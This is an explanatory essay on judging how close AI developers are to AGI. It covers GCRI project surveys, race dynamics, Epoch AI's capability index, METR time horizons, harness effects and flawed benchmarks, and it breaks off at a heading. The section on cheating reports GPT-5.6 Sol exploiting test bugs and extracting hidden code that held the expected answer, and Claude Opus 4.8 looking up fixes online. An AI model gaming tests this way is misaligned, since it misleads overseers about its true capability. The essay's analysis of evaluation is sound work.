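# Judging which AGI projects are closest to success, and why close competitors may race dangerously

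## What it means for a project to be close to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act competently across a wide range of domains, as people can. Most AI has been narrow. Deep Blue, for example, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. Researchers have wanted to build something more general since the field began, but the name is fairly recent. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay by Hu Zhe on a Chinese business site, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article about military automation, and almost nobody noticed. A few years later, some researchers needed a title for a book on machines with general abilities, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same phrase. Today some of the world's largest companies describe AGI as their goal, and a few of their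 executives think they have reached it.

An AGI project is an organised effort within a company, university or state to develop AGI. There are many, and outsiders want to know which are closest to succeeding.

Safety is the main reason to care how close projects are to AGI. Making a powerful system safe takes time, so a project that fears a rival will finish first has a reason to do less safety work, and its rivals have the same reason. A *race dynamic* is competition in which each project gives up safety work out of this fear. The temptation should be greatest when the projects are about equally able, because saving a few weeks could then change who wins, while a project two years ahead has time to be careful.

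### Four ways of being ahead

People who say a company is ahead in AI may mean any of four things, and the same company may not be ahead in all four.

People who call a project close to AGI may mean that it is big. Staff, money and computers are the easiest things for an outsider to count, but a large project can put all of them into a method that doesn't work.

When people say a company is close to AGI, they may mean that it has the best product. Users notice the product, and it is at least evidence that the company can build something. But a company chooses what to sell, at a price it thinks people will pay, and it may have a better model that it uses only internally. Another firm may build an excellent product on a model it licenses from somebody else, which is hardly evidence that the firm could build AGI.

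Or they may have speed of improvement in mind. A project with a mediocre product can be gaining on everyone.

Finally, they may mean that the company will probably reach AGI first. This is a forecast, and it depends on much more than the other three do, including whether the project's method can produce AGI, whether a court, regulator or accident stops it, whether it gets lucky, and what everyone else is doing. Each project's chance of being first, plus the chance that an unknown project is first and the chance that no one ever succeeds, must add up to one.

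*Project capability* means how able a project is to build AGI. It is the main ingredient in forecasting which project will come first. But a project's chance of coming first can fall even if its capability stays the same, for example because a competitor has doubled its effort.

A *lead* is how far one project is ahead of the next, measured in points on a performance index or in months. If the second project needs four months to match what the first can do today, the lead is four months. A *cluster* is a group of projects whose differences in capability are small compared with the uncertainty in measuring them. If two projects score three points apart on a scale accurate only to within five points, nobody can say with confidence which is ahead, and for most purposes it is better to treat them as level.

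### How the two GCRI surveys posed the question

Ranking AGI projects requires identifying them first. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American research organisation, has tried to do this twice. GCRI's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, published in November 2017, was the first attempt to identify every active AGI project and describe it for readers more interested in policy than engineering. Seth Baum, the institute's executive director, worked only from public material. He went through eleven earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists of projects, and added keyword searches and what he already knew. Baum (2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries.

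Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers. A project counted as active if it had shown any visible activity in the previous three years, even a blog post. They found 72 active projects in 37 countries.

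The count rose from 45 to 72 mostly because the later search found projects that the first had missed. Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the new methods to the earlier period and concluded that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, at least 25 more than the first search found. Most of the missed projects were small. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 list, 37 were in the two smallest size classes, and none was larger than medium.

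Both surveys recorded the same seven attributes for each project: the type of institution, whether the project published its source code, any military connections, the countries involved, its stated goals for AGI, its engagement with AGI safety, and its size. Most of these attributes bear on who would have to be regulated and by whom, and only indirectly on who might succeed. They are also relevant to the worry that projects will race dangerously. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public position on safety for 38 of the 72 projects. They classed 18 as actively working on safety, 12 as acknowledging the problem without any dedicated effort, and 4 as dismissive.

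Size is the attribute that comes nearest to capability. Baum had judged it informally in 2017. The 2020 survey had five bands, defined roughly by full-time staff:

| Size band | Full-time staff (approximate) | Active projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 30 |
| Small-medium | 5 to 15 | 23 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 13 |
| Medium-large | 30 to 50 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 |

The smallest projects appeared to be one person's hobby, while the largest had more than a hundred times as many staff. The four projects in the top size band were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two attempts to simulate the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Where a project didn't list its staff, the researchers looked for them on LinkedIn. If an organisation also did other work, they tried to estimate the size of only the part devoted to AGI.

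The researchers assigned projects to size bands based on staff numbers, part-time staff, outside collaborators, publications, funding, and what they called AGI accomplishments. Counting accomplishments makes size a slightly odd proxy for capability, since a project could move up a band partly because it had already achieved something. The survey's measure of size therefore consists mostly of inputs, with some results, and readers cannot tell from the band alone how much each contributed.

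### Why size stood in for capability

Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that a project's capacity for building AGI is arguably more important than its size, but capacity is harder to measure. It depends on things that projects often keep private, such as the talent of the staff, the money and computing power available, and the quality of the management. It also depends on whether the technical approach can work. Experts disagree about that, and the researchers couldn't settle it by reading public statements. So the researchers used size as a rough proxy, and warned that it might be "an imperfect or even misleading" one.

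The warning was fair, because two of the four projects in the top band were brain simulations, and neither is now among the developers at the frontier, the best performance any AI system has reached at a given date. Someone ranking the projects by size in 2020 would have put DeepMind and OpenAI near the top, which looks right in hindsight, but would have had no reason to place them above the two brain simulations, both from Lausanne. The ranking also could not have included Anthropic, now one of the leading developers, because it did not exist yet.

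A bigger problem with using the surveys today is which projects they left out. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that worked only on deep learning (training large neural networks on data, which is how today's leading models were made) unless the project had explicitly stated that it aimed to build AGI, because there were far too many to examine one by one. This excluded Google Brain, for example, which they judged to be focused on narrow AI. They also searched seven large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Alibaba, and found no AGI projects. They acknowledged that if AGI could come from deep learning, the landscape would look substantially different from the one they had described.

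They also searched only in English, and counted five projects led from China. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, in both English and Chinese. Most were about routine applications, but it found enough work on precursors of AGI to conclude that China's stated aim of building AGI is genuine. Because it examined papers rather than projects, it doesn't show that the count of five was wrong, but it does make that count a weak basis for saying that China was doing little work on AGI.

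Fitzgerald and colleagues left the assessment of capability to future research, which they suggested might consider each project's performance to date, the viability of its technical approach, and other factors. They thought this research worthwhile because more capable projects may deserve more attention from policymakers, and because "a cluster of projects with similar capabilities could lead to a risky race dynamic". The second idea came from a game-theoretic model published by Armstrong and colleagues in 2016, which assumed a uniform spread of capability across projects because no one knew the real one. Fitzgerald and colleagues added that even a careful assessment could miss the winner, which might be a small, underfunded group that gets lucky.

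The researchers did not regard a race as inevitable. Most of the larger projects were in the United States or allied countries, many professed to be working for humanity, and quite a few shared staff or parent organisations, which might help them cooperate. I would not rely much on the professed goals, though. Only 3 projects said they wanted a profit, while 45 belonged to for-profit corporations, and the researchers cautioned that some projects might pretend to be responsible while pursuing their own interests.

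### A race without an agreed finish line

Judging which project is closest to AGI also requires a definition of AGI. The one at the start of this section specifies how broad an AGI's abilities must be, but not how good it must be at each task. As Fitzgerald and colleagues noted, an AI can be general without being highly sophisticated. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Caporal (2026), *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hu's essay for Huxiu compares this definition with three others. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of reasoning, looks at how efficiently a system learns, DeepMind at its profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic at how much it accelerates research. Hu argues that these definitions are incompatible, and that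 the same model passes or fails depending on which one is used.

What counts as AGI stopped being a purely academic question in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, the scholarly society behind the field's conference and journal, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had offered a definition, a test or a threshold. When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied, by Hu's account, that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept.

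Two months later Ethan Mollick judged a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, by his own definition of AGI, which is being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he concluded that the model "almost" met it, since it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. That same month, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level, was already here, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

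*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes an "illusion of consensus" in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. In a 2014 review of the field, Ben Goertzel thought that tests for the arrival of human-level AGI might be fairly straightforward, such as whether a robot can graduate from university, but that measures of partial progress would be contested. His warning still applies, because judging which project is closest requires measuring partial progress, and the tests of arrival have turned out to be contested as well.

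Which project is closest to AGI can depend on where AGI begins. Suppose that project A stands at 150 points on some scale and gains 10 a year, while project B stands at 140 and gains 20. If AGI begins at 155 points, A is closer, because it needs six months and B needs nine. If AGI begins at 170, B is closer, because it needs only a year and a half while A needs two years. Both would reach 160 points in a year, so however good our measurements are, we can't tell which project is closer without knowing whether AGI begins above or below 160.

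A project that is ahead on every reasonable measure, and improving at least as fast as its rivals, will reach AGI first however AGI is defined, if those trends hold. In other cases, a claim that some project is closest makes sense only if it specifies a test and the score that counts as AGI. Developers can cut corners in a race without agreeing on what AGI is, as long as each believes that there is something to win and that someone else may be about to win it.

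## Turning test results into a lead measured in months

There is no agreed test for AGI, so people who compare projects rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. One benchmark might consist of hard mathematics problems and another of bugs to repair in real software. A project's *performance record* is the dated results of its systems on benchmarks and in practical use.

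A single benchmark doesn't stay useful for long. When it is new, every model may score close to zero, and a few months or years later every good model scores close to 100%. In either case, the scores don't show which model is better. Developers also run different tests, so two models may have no results in common. To say that one project is four months ahead of another, someone has to combine many tests into one scale and work out how fast the best models improve on it.

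### How many benchmarks become one number

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from results on 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematics. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the paper and employed two of its five authors, but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

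The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Suppose model A easily beats model B on one test, and B ties with model C on another. A is probably better than C, even though A and C never took the same test. With enough overlaps of this kind, it is possible to estimate how able every model is and how hard every test is, all at once. The formula is:

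score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, C − D is zero and the model should score 50%.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models pass that halfway point. If all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a model that can do one can do nearly all of them. The LessWrong forum essay *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off. A test with questions of similar difficulty detects small differences between models, but only within a narrow range of ability. If the designer spreads the same number of questions over many levels of difficulty, the test works over a wider range but gives noisier results.

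Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on their scale. WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, it predicts 23% and 88%. The same gap on the scale can therefore produce similar scores on one test and very different scores on another.

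To estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had taken every test. They dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A program then started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

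The test results alone don't determine the scale. The predictions stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The published ECI uses larger numbers. In the table that Epoch AI released with its data of 1 September 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. They are the only two models without a margin of error, apparently because they anchor the scale. One unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points. Differences between scores are meaningful, but the zero is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80.

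Ho and colleagues treat ability as a single number for simplicity, and acknowledge that it isn't one. The assumption works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for about 81% of the variation between models, and on those with more than 25, it accounts for 71%. But its errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several do worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Anthropic and Google have probably worked on different things, and a single score doesn't show that difference.

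The formula is also least reliable for the leading projects. The newest benchmarks best separate these projects, but Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of those benchmarks because few models had yet scored well on them.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

An ECI of 160 means little by itself. Epoch AI offers curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark, but then you need to know what 40% on that benchmark means. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit, time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

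Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in 2025. They assembled tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anything from a few seconds to many hours. They timed people doing them, had each AI model attempt them, and fitted a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β measures how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which comes from a higher point on the same curve and is always shorter. For example, if each doubling in task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.7, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model that succeeds at eight-hour tasks 50% of the time would then succeed at two-hour tasks about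 80% of the time.

The hours measure how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish it in minutes. A model with an eight-hour horizon also cannot do half of everything that people do in a working day, since most jobs are not much like METR's tasks.

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate its horizon. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, there are too few failures to determine the long end of the curve. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". METR's measure therefore can't currently rank the leading projects, which is unfortunate because it is the easiest one to understand.

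*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how unreliable a time horizon estimate can be. Unlike METR's horizon, this one is for GPT-6 Astra answering without first writing out its reasoning. On short-answer tasks, the fitted curve gave 150 minutes. The test set had few long tasks, so the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour.

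The two measures mostly agree where both work. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models METR had timed to fit a formula that predicts time horizon from capability, then checked it on the rest. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with typically 62% for individual benchmarks. It predicts that a gain of two ECI points makes the time horizon about a third longer.

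### From points to months

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Another Epoch AI estimate is 15 points a year. On its September 2026 page about GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI put that model at 167 and Anthropic's model of 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1, at 165. That two-point lead equals about 1.7 months of progress at the frontier if scores rise by 14 points a year, or 1.6 months if they rise by 15.

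I would not take the decimal seriously, partly because the scores are rounded. Two scores that round to 167 and 165 could be one to three points apart, a lead of roughly one to two and a half months.

The margins of error matter more. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5, the leading model in the data of 1 September, and intervals nearly as wide for its closest competitors. If the September models are about as uncertain, each score could easily be three points too high or too low, which is more than the gap between them. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the odds are about three to one that Astra is the more capable model. The errors are probably not independent, since a misjudged benchmark shifts both scores, which would make the comparison somewhat more reliable than the two intervals suggest. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic belong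 in one cluster.

The table below lists each developer's best model in Epoch AI's 1 September data, which did not yet include Fable 5.1 or Astra. The last column converts each model's gap from Claude Fable 5 into months, at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | 90% interval | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 0.7 |
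| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2 to 159.6 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6 to 158.3 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5 to 158.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 153.5 to 157.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4 to 157.8 | 6.3 |

The scores fall into two clusters about four points apart. Anthropic and OpenAI are less than a point apart, and the other six are within 2.2 points of one another, which is too close to rank them with any confidence.

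Astra's release put the six followers 10 to 12 points behind the best model, instead of 5 to 7. Their lag grew from between four and six months to between eight and ten, although none of them had got worse. Frontier scores rise in jumps, so a lag looks short just before the leader releases a model and long just after. Astra's score was unsurprising given Epoch AI's trend line, which gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8 for the next record model. Google's row is out of date, because Google has released several Gemini 4 models this autumn.

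A lead in months is not a forecast of when the follower will catch up. On 28 May 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, its best model at the time, which scored four points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. By the usual conversion, Anthropic was more than three months behind. Twelve days later it released Claude Fable 5 and took the lead. Anthropic had presumably been working on Fable 5 for some time, but nobody outside the company could score it before its release.

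Converting a point gap into months assumes that a follower improves as fast as the frontier does, and followers often don't. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.6 points behind the leader, or about six weeks. Over the next six months, the best score of any Google model rose by only 2.5 points, instead of the roughly seven points expected from the trend.

A developer's own announcement may not reliably show who is ahead. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts it 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, but OpenAI chose which tests to highlight. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which Fable had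 used a fallback model.

Even in a fair comparison, a gap of 5.5 percentage points on one test would be hard to convert into a lead in months. Near the middle of the logistic curve, a model's score rises by α/4 for each unit of capability, where α is the curve's slope parameter. If α is 1, the gap corresponds to about five ECI points, or four and a half months, but if α is 3, it corresponds to a month and a half.

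### Why two indices can disagree on the order

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a rival index that is simpler than the ECI because the company sets the weights itself instead of inferring each test's difficulty. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine tests, in which knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for 25%.

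In September, Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both at 53. Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, against 52% for Fable, so Fable must have done better on other tests. If Artificial Analysis had given Terminal-Bench another ten percentage points of weight and reduced the other weights in proportion, Astra would have led by most of a point. Someone who cares about coding and someone who cares about science could reasonably choose different weights and disagree about who is ahead without either being wrong.

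The tied scores also don't account for cost. Astra cost $3.26 a task and Fable cost $7.63. If more efficient methods mean a project is closer to AGI, this is a reason to put OpenAI ahead.

A weighted average treats a gain of ten percentage points on a test as equally valuable wherever it occurs. The formula behind the ECI implies that a model needs about six times as much extra capability to go from 89% to 99% on a test as to go from 50% to 60%. A project that improves its results on nearly solved tests can therefore raise its average as much as a project that starts to solve harder tests.

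In June, the two indices ranked two pairs of models in opposite orders. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55, while GPT-5.5 is a point ahead on the ECI. Among models from China, Artificial Analysis had DeepSeek V4 Pro one point above Kimi K2.6, while Kimi is nearly two points ahead on the ECI. This matters little, because the ECI's intervals for each pair overlap. When two competent indices disagree on the order of two models, the models are probably about level.

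Another difficulty is that Artificial Analysis sometimes scores more than one model under a single name. When Claude Fable 5 declines a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Artificial Analysis (2026) found refusals and fallbacks in 9% of tasks on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The score measures what a customer would get, which isn't quite the same as what the new model can do.

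You also can't read a trend from the Artificial Analysis index over time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June, and its successor scored 53 in September, because Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between. Epoch AI estimates old and new models together on one scale, so its ECI is the better basis for measuring a lead in months.

### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI notes that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the leading model changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

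By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI had the best released model for about 80% of the period. In eight of the 17 changes in the lead, one OpenAI model replaced another. The lead passed from one company to another only nine times. Google led twice, for 16 days and for 23. Anthropic led twice in 2024, for about four months in total, and then not again until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That model stayed on top for twelve weeks, until Anthropic replaced it with Fable 5.1, which GPT-6 Astra passed within days.

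Many of the changes were also too small to be sure of. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but their scores had uncertainty intervals seven to nine points wide. GPT-4 may well have remained the best model in the world for some weeks afterwards.

GPT-4 stayed in the lead for so long partly because progress was slow. Models that don't reason at length improved by about 6 points a year, so a two-point lead amounted to about four months. At today's faster pace, the same lead amounts to less than two months. When everyone is improving quickly, a project needs a bigger lead in points to be the same number of months ahead.

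### How far behind the Chinese and open-weight models are

So far the conversion has used an average rate of progress. For models that trail the frontier, a more direct method is to look up how many months earlier another model first scored at least as high. This uses only past results. The next table applies it to some of the Chinese models that set a national record in Epoch AI's data.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First model to score as high | Lag in months |
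|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

Twelve Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, set national records between January 2025 and the end of August 2026, and their median lag was a little over five months. The lag grew through the second half of 2025 and shrank in 2026, but I wouldn't read much into either change, given the margins of error.

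DeepSeek-R1 is the most famous case, and the figure of 1.1 months understates its lag. R1 scored three points higher than o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and three points lower than o1, released that December. No model released between those two scored higher than o1-mini, so the first model to score at least as high as R1 was o1, and the 1.1 months are counted from its release. Counting from o1-mini instead gives a lag of 4.3 months. The true lag is probably between the two figures.

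Some followers are further behind. An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but some leading Chinese models are not open-weight, so the lag for open-weight models can differ from the lag for Chinese models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.0, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which is not open-weight, had scored higher than GLM-5.2 a month before, with a lag of five months.

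The gap on the Artificial Analysis index looked large that June. The best open-weight models scored 44 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. Those 16 points can't reliably be converted into months, because the index changes too often to have a settled rate of progress.

The lag also depends on the kind of work. In September, Artificial Analysis ran AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine business processes. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 62%. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but scored seven points below GPT-6 Astra.

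A short lag on tests doesn't prove that a follower could have made the same progress alone. The follower may have trained its model on the outputs of a leading model, which is called distillation. Some of its capability would then depend on having a leader to follow.

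## Why a performance record can mislead

Distillation is one of several things that can make a project's test results a poor guide to its capability. Testers may run a model in unsuitable software, the model may cheat, the questions may be faulty, and the developer may withhold some of its results or models. These problems can change the ranking of projects because they affect some more than others, and the leading projects are often only a month or two apart.

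### The software around the model

To have a language model play a game or repair a program, testers need a *harness*, software that gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions it outputs and controls how much of its earlier work is included in its input.

The harness made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few moves they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, both published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer and preserves only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses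 long histories. The higher score was also cheaper to achieve, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on the settings it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

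A generic harness understates the ability of a model that relies on features the harness lacks. A harness built around one developer's features favors that developer over rivals tested without their own features. After Astra's launch, many reports, including one from TNW, misleadingly compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

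ARC Prize now reports both Standard and adapter scores and labels them. The Standard score is better for comparing OpenAI with its rivals. But the adapter score may be more relevant for judging how far OpenAI is from AGI, because a project can build whatever software it likes around its model.

### When a model cheats

METR (2026) had a different problem, cheating, when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. METR says a model cheats if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

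METR usually counts these attempts as failures, which gave Sol an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because few results remained for the longest tasks. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. By Ho and colleagues' formula for converting between the two measures, that gap equals about 22 ECI points, or more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Sol's ranking also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not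 significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other results that OpenAI had shared.

Counting cheating as success makes a project look stronger than it is, but counting it as failure can make the project look too weak, because the model might have succeeded without the shortcut. An experiment by Cursor, which makes coding software, suggests that this second error can be large. According to Hyrax (2026), a company blog, Cursor examined how Claude Opus 4.8 had solved problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test. In 63% of its successes, the model had found the fix in the software project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

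Lookups accounted for about 55 points of the model's original score, but blocking them lowered it by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those problems without looking anything up. If Cursor had instead marked every lookup as a failure, the model would have scored 32%.

The best correction is to close the shortcut and run the test again, but this works only for shortcuts that testers notice. If a model cheats without being caught, its score is too high under any of METR's rules.

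### Broken and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Experienced engineers checked the problems for OpenAI in 2024, and AI developers then widely used the benchmark to show how well their models could program.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many of the benchmark's problems were faulty after all. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that wasn't in the instructions, and others checked for repairs that nobody had asked for.

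These faults make good models look weaker than they are. About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a perfect programmer who failed all of them would score about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, which left little room to tell the leading projects apart.

Leaks, by contrast, raise scores. Because the problems and their solutions are public, developers can easily train on them by accident. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on release notes describing the change that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the problems. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details that could only have come from training. OpenAI did not work out how many points each model gained this way, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores.

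OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human checks found that 27.4% of the test's 731 public problems were broken, and a separate review by engineers found that 34.1% were. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the software projects' histories.

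The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If OpenAI's audit is right, only 66% to 73% of the problems were sound, so at least 8 to 14 points of that score came from broken ones. Lax tests explain some of those passes, since the engineers found that an incomplete repair could pass the tests for 9.4% of the problems. The benchmark can therefore understate a model's ability on some problems and overstate it on others.

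OpenAI now wants experts to write new questions and keep them private. This should reduce leaks, but outsiders must trust whoever holds the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations that hide part or all of their tests. One risk is that nobody else can check the questions. SWE-bench Verified looked sound for a year and a half after experts had reviewed it. An outsider could audit SWE-Bench Pro only because its problems were public.

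### Publishing only the best score

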